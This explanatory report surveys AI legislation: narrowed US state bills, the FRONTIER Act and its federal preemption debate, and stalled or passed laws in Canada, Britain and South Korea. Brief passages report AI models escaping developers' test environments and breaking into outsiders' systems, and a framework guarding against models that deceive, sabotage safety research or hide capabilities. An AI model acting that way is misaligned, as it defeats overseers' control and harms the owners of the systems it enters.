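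California's approach looks better than Colorado's notices for anyone it covers who faces a single bad decision. It helps just as little with bias, because a reviewer who checks one firing at a time won't see a pattern. Both kinds of narrowing removed the duty to test for patterns, the one thing all the broad bills had in common. The closest surviving requirement is in medicine. According to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom also signed a requirement on September 30 that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. That is close to AB 1018's idea, applied to one industry, though the announcement doesn't link the two.

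Narrowing a bill was not enough to get it signed. AB 2930 still died after it was narrowed to one use, and SB 2 lost much of its duty in 2025, but Lamont still opposed it. The two narrower bills that later succeeded in those states also responded to what each governor wanted. Connecticut's included Lamont's own proposals on children and social media, and California's addressed Newsom's written objections. Bauer-Kahan had no veto message to answer, because none of her general bills reached the governor's desk.

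## How did the US Congress divide up its broad AI bill?

Congress could undo many of the state laws described so far, because a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws that conflict with it. For most of 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws while putting little in their place. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, instead proposed strict federal duties for the largest AI developers in exchange for a three-year halt to state laws on the development of AI models. Their 269-page draft, which also dealt with schools, layoffs, cybersecurity and research, was split up after seven weeks.

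### What Congress tried first

In May 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense research and left Senate committees to write the rules. Members then introduced bills that each dealt with one problem. A 2024 Senate bill, S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

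In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department evaluate advanced models before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department already runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers, but both industry and civil liberties groups were likely to question the choice of an energy agency. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that year to protect AI whistleblowers, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version. None of these bills became law.

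Preemption of state AI laws came closer to passing. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. That November, Republicans again sought support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

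Trump then signed the executive order of December 11, 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and asked advisers for a preemption bill to send to Congress. The department intervened against Colorado's act four months later. A court can strike down only the law in front of it, and only for a legal reason, so companies that wanted one national rule still needed Congress.

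### What was in the 269 pages

Obernolte wrote the draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, meaning a text for comment that they had not yet formally introduced. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* divides it into four titles:

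- Frontier AI: safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblowers and preemption, along with tougher penalties for fraud committed with AI and a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech.
- Workforce: AI teaching in schools and colleges, better data on jobs, employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and a rule that mass-layoff notices must disclose AI's part in the job losses.
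- Cybersecurity: a ten-year renewal of the 2015 law that lets companies share information about threats, and grants for people who maintain critical open-source software.
- Research and international cooperation: testing programs, prize competitions, alliances on technical standards, and a permanent National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged that for many companies the rules on frontier models mattered most. Those rules would have applied in full to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold California uses. They would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the AI Safety Institute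 under President Biden. Twice a year the verifier would have checked whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois requires a check only of whether the developer is following its framework.

In return, the draft would have preempted any state or local law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws and the right to sue for ordinary civil wrongs would have survived. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks would be preempted. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing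 a law and preempting it.

The draft would also have ended CAISI's own powers after three years. States would have regained their authority just as the office that licensed the auditors lost its powers. The shared deadline would have forced Congress to renew the whole deal or drop it, but a stalled renewal could have left the country with neither federal nor state audits.

Preemption drew most of the objections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake". ARI had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state earlier that week. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported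 that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Industry, which preemption was meant to satisfy, was happier, though the trade group NetChoice complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" and feared for trade secrets.

### Where the pieces went

The draft was split up without being voted down, partly because its sponsors revised the frontier title on its own and partly because several other sections already existed as separate bills. Obernolte and other members had first introduced a bill for the research resource in 2023, and Obernolte had sponsored one in 2024 to give the federal AI center a basis in law. The draft included both proposals, but they could still advance without it.

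Committee jurisdiction probably influenced how Congress divided the bill. A single bill on fraud, layoffs, schools, cybersecurity and frontier models would have needed to go through several House committees, any of which could have delayed it. The House Science Committee went ahead with ten bills, which it approved on June 25, three weeks after the draft appeared. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) lists them.

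| Part of the June draft | Separate bill | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier frameworks, reports, audits and preemption | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | With two committees, no vote |
| Legal basis for CAISI | Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent | Cleared House Science unanimously |
| National AI Research Resource | Obernolte's bill to put it into law | Cleared House Science 29 to 0 |
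| Template for documenting AI models | Pilot program for voluntary documentation | Cleared House Science unanimously |
| AI education | Bill on National Science Foundation programs; bill on AI literacy in schools | Both cleared House Science, the second with one vote against |
| Whistleblower protection | Grassley and Obernolte's bill of 2025 | Not among the June bills |
| Layoff notices and job forecasts | None among the June bills | Not among the June bills |

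The bill on CAISI is evidently the one on the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* page, since it would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center's proposed funding fell from $100 million a year in the broad draft to $20 million in the separate bill. Obernolte called the lower figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center would need. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more money but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Congress had given the center up to $10 million for 2026.

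The bills that moved fastest set up programs, grants, research or voluntary guidelines and imposed almost no requirements on companies. That explains the unanimous votes better than any sudden agreement on AI, since members quarreled over data centers at the same session. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centers' energy and water use if she offered an amendment about nearby communities.

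Even the easy bills then stalled. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The House had passed a bill on data centers and energy costs the day before, so it had time for related subjects.

### The frontier part, before and after

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on July 23. It meets the strictest test of a successor because, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors developed it as part of the broader draft. Trahan's office called it an updated version of the "Commerce-focused portions".

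| | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need an audit | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Audits | Licensed verifier checks compliance and adequacy twice a year | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifier also assesses the very largest developers |
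| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors; double back pay | No rule |
| Highest penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Federal power to stop a model | No rule | Temporary emergency orders |
| State laws overridden | Those aimed at developing AI models | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
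| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |

The sponsors changed which developers are covered as well as what they must do. The FRONTIER Act determines coverage mostly by spending, which addresses the New York sponsors' complaint about revenue tests. Its top tier of "very large" developers consists of companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said this would spare startups. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows officials to raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, not lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to build, a regulator could not adjust the thresholds to cover their developers.

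The reporting duty became much broader than in any of the three state laws. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, largely as in SB 1047. Losing control of a model also counts.

The July text also allows much larger fines than New York's law. A developer that sends one incident report ten days late could be fined up to $10 million under the Act, because each day counts as a separate violation. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. State attorneys general who opt in may also sue under the federal law, but not while the US attorney general is suing the same company over the same violation.

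The sponsors split auditing into two jobs. The yearly compliance audit would nearly copy the Illinois one, including the rule on how long a developer must keep the report. That rule goes back to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The auditor would need no federal license and would check only whether the developer followed its own framework. However, that framework would have to meet minimum requirements written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, something no state law yet requires.

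Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Taken literally, this would allow the release of a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $20 billion. The verifier would lose its license if models it had approved fell short of the standard, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it.

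Under the new emergency power, a verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final one 90, renewal requires a fresh finding, and the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order. SB 1047 would have barred an unreasonably risky release in advance, whereas here a company may release the model first, and the government must act to stop it. The section would also prevent federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

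The FRONTIER Act leaves out the whistleblower section. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI complained that workers would have no channel for reporting violations of the new law. The most likely reason for the omission is procedural, since the sponsors kept only the parts that concerned the Commerce Department, and the Labor Department usually handles retaliation against workers. The gap is still serious, because a regulator that relies on companies' own reports needs people inside those companies who can say when a report is missing.

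The frontier rules also dropped CAISI, along with the draft's $100 million a year and the power to hire experts above normal government pay. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the bill gives nearly all the work to an under secretary who exists only in a definition. The Act lets the under secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Reading incident reports, licensing verifiers and writing three sets of rules within 180 days would need other funding. The separate bills no longer fit together, because the House Science bill would make CAISI permanent while the FRONTIER Act gives it no role.

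### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

A federal law can relate to state laws in two main ways. It can set a floor, meaning minimum duties that apply everywhere, and any state may require more. It can also set a ceiling, meaning the most that anyone can require, which overrides stricter state rules.

A frontier model developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $700 million on AI over the past three years would pass the Illinois revenue test, so from 2028 it would have to hire an independent auditor every year. It would need no federal audit, because its AI spending is below the $1 billion required to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. The Illinois audit would continue if the Act set a minimum standard, but would end without a replacement if the Act set a maximum standard.

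For a bigger company covered by both laws, the difference shows up later. If the federal law is a minimum, Illinois could require its auditors in 2029 to also judge whether safety limits are strict enough for every developer above $500 million, but if it is a ceiling, the state would have to wait for Congress. Even under a minimum, companies might not have to pay for two audits, because Illinois can accept equivalent federal standards.

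The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would cap state regulation of AI in a small area. The sponsors' summary says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on transparency, outside verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the cap appears to cover existing laws, since the summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. States would keep their rules on AI use, children, and government purchasing, and California's law on training data would probably survive.

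Narrowing the override won over one of the draft's main critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June text but called the new one "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had advised California's panel on whistleblowers, called the new text the best AI safety bill ever introduced "in any jurisdiction", though with flaws. He was quoted in her office's *What They're Saying*, a press release that collected favorable comments. Even there, Encode AI's Nathan Calvin, a veteran of the SB 1047 campaign, said important issues remained.

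ARI still objected, and its strongest objection was about timing. By its reading, state laws would stop applying as soon as the Act became law, while the federal duties would take effect in stages. Had the president signed the Act on October 1, 2026, the incident reporting system could have opened as late as March 30, 2027, and the first federal frameworks and compliance audits would have been due by October 1, 2027. Licensed verifiers would have come later still, because developers would have had a year from the day the first verifier was ready to work. California's framework and reporting rules, in force since January 2026, would have stopped applying immediately. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, also asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements were ready.

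ARI also objects that the override has no end date. The sponsors accepted a narrower override in exchange for making it permanent. That trade may suit a state that mainly wants to regulate chatbots or hiring software, but it is a poor one for California, because the override would cover most of what the state's officials recommended in November.

### From the summer to December

New incidents strengthened the sponsors' case, but the bill did not get a vote. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, noted on the day they introduced it that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, her co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for a September committee session and new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language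 to FRONTIER Act*). As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. A week later, Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

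Senators were meanwhile working on a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted developers of the most advanced models to have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. These provisions closely resemble the duty of reasonable care and the release ban in SB 1047, neither of which any state has enacted for frontier models. The bill would also override state AI laws. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They disagreed over who should test the models and had published no text by mid-September.

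In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On September 29, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with Trump. Members of Congress who disliked regulation could cite the accord when arguing against new laws.

In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework on catastrophic risk the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require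 evaluators to be licensed, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department block a model first and defend its order afterward. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

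On November 19 Trahan proposed revisions that would preserve stricter state laws. This would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum and remove the objection critics had made to the project since June. It would also remove much of what industry and many Republicans wanted from a federal law. Obernolte had defended the July bill as a way to give developers "clear rules of the road".

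Any version has little time to pass, including the SAFE AI Act, which so far exists only in outline. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and party control in Congress changes that month. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills, and a new majority would decide which ones got a hearing.

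## What followed stalled national AI bills in other countries?

Canada's government introduced a national AI bill in 2022, and Britain's promised one in 2024. Neither has become law, although neither parliament voted the idea down. Both governments turned to narrower subjects, such as privacy, children's safety and cyber security. A broad AI bill also failed in South Korea, but its National Assembly passed another seven months later.

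### What Canada's bill would have required

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Its first two parts dealt with privacy. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have been the country's first general AI law.

AIDA was closer to Colorado's 2024 act than to SB 1047. Companies that developed, offered or ran a "high-impact" AI system commercially would have had to:

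- identify and reduce the risks of harm and of biased output, and check that their safeguards worked
- keep records of how they had done so
- publish a plain-language description of the system and its safeguards
- tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to

The minister could have ordered an audit of a company suspected of breaking these rules and, without going to court, ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Companies that broke the rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3 percent of their global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum was C$25 million or 5 percent for a few crimes, such as knowingly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did. Individuals could have gone to prison for those crimes. AIDA would have given injured people no right to sue.

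### Why critics disliked it

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) left the criteria for a "high-impact system," its central term, to later regulations. Those regulations would also have settled much of what counted as an adequate safeguard. A lender that scored loan applications with software in 2022 could not have told from the text whether the bill covered it. In March 2023 the industry department estimated that the regulations would take about two years after the bill passed.

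The best argument for leaving these details to regulation was that officials can change a regulation faster than Parliament can amend a statute. SB 1047 also left later updates to an agency, but it at least set its first thresholds in the bill. Canadian members of Parliament would have approved large fines without knowing which companies might have to pay them.

Critics also objected that the government held no public consultation before introducing AIDA. Champagne's officials later met hundreds of interested parties, but academics and civil society groups complained that these meetings were by invitation and that businesses dominated them. Another complaint was that the proposed AI and Data Commissioner would have lacked independence, because the commissioner would have worked inside the industry department, which also promotes the AI industry.

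In November 2023 Champagne sent the committee studying the bill a long set of amendments. They named seven classes of high-impact system, including software used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The amendments addressed much of the complaint that the bill was vague. But they came 17 months after it was introduced, and some critics wanted Champagne to withdraw AIDA and start again.

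### How it died, and who left it dead

AIDA was delayed because it was the last part of a privacy bill. The committee began voting on individual clauses in spring 2024, starting with the privacy part, and never reached AIDA. That autumn, an unrelated dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House of Commons. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including the one containing AIDA.

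Canadian MPs can revive a bill from the previous session by passing a motion. They had no chance to, because the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election the day before Parliament was due to return.

AIDA died because of the parliamentary timetable, but the Liberals, who had written it, won the election under Carney and could have introduced it again. Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister, and within weeks Solomon said that Canada would put less weight on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He ruled out reintroducing Bill C-27 unchanged.

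In September 2025 Solomon appointed a task force of more than two dozen people and gave them 30 days to advise on a national AI strategy. California's panel had taken about nine months. Regulation was only a small part of the task force's job, since the strategy covered research, skills, investment and infrastructure as well as safety. Civil society groups again complained that the process was rushed and included too many business members.

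### What Canada introduced instead

The Canadian government released the strategy in June 2026, in the last two weeks of the parliamentary sitting, along with a bill to keep children under 16 off social media and a long-awaited privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

The privacy bill, C-36, succeeds the privacy part of Bill C-27. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026) reported that the bill would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data. It also includes rights against automated decision-making and fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

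Both provisions come more directly from the privacy part of Bill C-27 than from AIDA. That part already entitled people to an explanation of important automated decisions, and it had the same maximum fine. AIDA's duties on the companies that build and run high-impact systems do not seem to have come back. A loan applicant could use C-36 to question a decision about herself, whereas AIDA would have required the lender to look for bias even if no one asked. Colorado dropped that same duty in 2026.

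Even these rights are years away. The law professor Michael Geist estimated that C-36 would not take effect until about 2030, Parliament Audit reported. Solomon said the government wanted to be "super careful" about surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. The Canadian Press' *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026) gave 2028 as the earliest likely date for those rules.

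Canada is also addressing harmful content. In December 2025 the government introduced Bill C-16, which would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It also plans a single regulator for online safety and privacy, which has drawn both praise and concern, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. An online harms bill that died on the same day as AIDA had already proposed a digital safety commission. The new regulator would take over enforcement of the privacy law from the independent privacy commissioner, so Canada may end up with the powerful digital regulator that AIDA's critics wanted, but without AIDA's rules for it to enforce.

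### Britain's bill that nobody has seen

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July, in the King's Speech setting out its plans for Parliament, the new Labour government said only that it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" and did not list an AI bill.

Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill. Early in 2025 the press reported that they were waiting to see what the Trump administration would do. By that June they had decided on a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, which meant at least another year's delay. The plan became broader as it was delayed, whereas in most American states bills became narrower. Copyright was a poor subject to add to an urgent bill, since musicians and publishers were already fighting the government over it in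 the House of Lords.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, gave AI a seat in the cabinet but has not promised a bill. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without a license, but that is not a ban on training. British copyright law also does not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it in London.

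### What Britain did instead

In 2025, Parliament passed a data law that made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, including with AI. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* on October 12, 2026, Narayan cited that ban and a planned ban on social media for under-16s as proof that the government acts when new harms appear. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

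Britain's main vehicle for legislation on frontier models is now the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It was written to protect services such as hospitals, energy and water, and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said it would consider using the bill's reporting system for AI incidents and near misses, and would look at the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Days later, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

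A bill about essential services is an awkward fit for frontier AI. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment and broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the attack within 24 hours. The developer would probably know much more about what went wrong, but it would have no duty to report unless Parliament adds one.

On November 18 a committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* found ten gaps and noted that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Most of the gaps correspond to tools in SB 1047. The table compares six of the gaps with what ministers offered in October and November.

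| Gap named by the committee | What the government had offered |
|---|---|
| No legal power to get access to models | Proposed clause in the cyber bill |
| No independent check of safety claims | Support for firms that verify AI, with details to follow |
| No compulsory incident reports | A promise to consider them under the cyber bill |
| No power to halt a release | A request that companies not release systems they can't control |
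| Too little protection for whistleblowers | A request that companies listen to their scientists' warnings |
| Weak liability and redress | Nothing specific |

The MPs were asking for liability rules, which the European Commission had also given up on when it withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

Burnham's response is mainly international. On November 30 he announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on four principles, including openness about risks and checks by independent experts (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He asked AI companies to be transparent but announced no law requiring it. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws".

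In December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His concern differs from the American governors' fear that companies would leave, because most frontier developers are not in Britain.

Reynolds has a point about strict rules, since a company might well delay a British launch if it first had to satisfy a British regulator. The argument is much weaker against disclosure requirements. California, whose economy is about as large as Britain's, has required safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, and the biggest developers still sell their models there. British access to AI models also depends on decisions that no British law would affect. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive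 that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the American research institute CSIS.

### South Korea passed the broad law

In February 2023, a subcommittee of South Korea's National Assembly approved a bill that merged several AI proposals. Civic groups and the national human rights commission objected to its principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later. The bill went no further and expired with the Assembly's term in May 2024.

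The next Assembly started again with 19 bills and merged them into one, leaving out that principle. It passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, with 260 votes in favor (Seoulz), even though President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier and the Assembly had impeached him on December 14. Eleven days after the vote, a much milder political crisis ended Canada's AIDA.

The Korean bill survived largely because the ruling and opposition parties had already agreed on it, as MLex reported, so it did not depend on the president's position. The opposition also held a majority in the Assembly. In Canada, the Liberals governed without a majority, and the other parties had not agreed on a text to save.

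The Act was easier to agree on because it promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it, which gave companies and ministries reasons to want it passed. Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. A company must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, label what generative AI produces, and check before launch whether its system counts as high-impact. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law doesn't ban any uses of AI.

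South Korea's AI law imposes broad duties but small penalties. A company that fails to label AI content can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. California's maximum for frontier developers is $1 million, about 49 times as much. South Korea's safety rules for frontier models depend on computing power, so they will probably apply to only a few of the most advanced models.

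The government also put off most enforcement. The Act took effect on January 22, 2026, but the science ministry said it would not investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in exceptional cases. The US International Trade Administration, which advises exporters, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation". Colorado's legislators postponed the law itself, whereas Korean companies already have the duties but risk little by ignoring them for now.

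Eight months later, many were still unsure what the duties meant. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Cho, 2026) reported that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online inquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the period without fines beyond January 2027, arguing that officials had still not settled the detailed standards (Kim, 2026, *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"*). Small firms and startups also said they weren't ready.

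Legislators have begun to change the Act piece by piece. An (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amendment bills between June 22 and August 3. One would exempt simple edits, such as color correction, from the labeling rule. Others would make the law stricter by letting the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, or by classifying software that assigns and manages workers as high-impact. Only one amendment had taken effect by then, on July 21, and it mostly helps the industry. It lets public bodies give preference to certified AI products (NewsTomato, *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다*, 2026).

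South Korea is a counterexample to the pattern of narrower successor laws, since one law covers chatbots, hiring software and frontier models, but it is a much weaker counterexample when it comes to the law's force. Sponsors in California and New York got their laws signed by removing duties. Korean legislators kept a wide range of duties but attached small fines, which the ministry then suspended.

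### A veto leaves more behind

When a governor vetoes a bill, a majority has already voted for a finished text, and the governor usually explains the veto. SB 53 and SB 947 both grew out of what Newsom said or set up when he vetoed their predecessors. Canada's AIDA ended with a prorogation that had nothing to do with AI, which gave drafters no guidance about which parts were unacceptable. British drafters have even less to build on, because nobody has published the promised AI bill. The cyber bill is only loosely a successor, since it covers some of the same risks.

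Ministers in a parliamentary system also rarely need a veto, because they control most of the timetable. They can stop a bill by not introducing it, and they don't have to defend that decision in a formal message. New leaders made this easier in Canada and the UK. Carney and Burnham each took over from a prime minister of their own party, and neither was personally tied to the earlier promise.

Fear of losing business helped stall AI bills in these countries, as it did in the American states. Solomon's emphasis on economic benefits resembles the arguments of Governors Polis and Lamont, and politicians in each case mostly asserted the danger without measuring it. South Korea's legislators addressed the same fear by putting industry support and regulatory duties in one law. Canada's government could have done the same in June 2026, when it published a strategy to promote AI, but it left AIDA's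 duties out of the accompanying bills.

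## Have the narrower laws worked so far?

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the only state frontier AI law with enough of a record to judge. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems.

A disclosure law can work by getting companies to publish the documents it requires, by helping officials learn things they would otherwise have missed, or by making companies behave more safely. So far there is fair evidence that companies publish the documents, strong evidence that the year's most important incidents did not reach the state through the law, and almost no evidence that the law has made companies safer.

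### What companies have published

The legislature found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them, though not all of them reported enough. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where the state's Office of Emergency Services takes reports, repeats this finding. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed anything.

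It is also hard to find out who has complied, because companies post their frameworks themselves and don't have to file them with the state. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She did not name a company that had failed to comply. She had just said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, so she may have been questioning whether the law covered anyone.

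The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of these changes may predate the law, and the law allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it does so openly.

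### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

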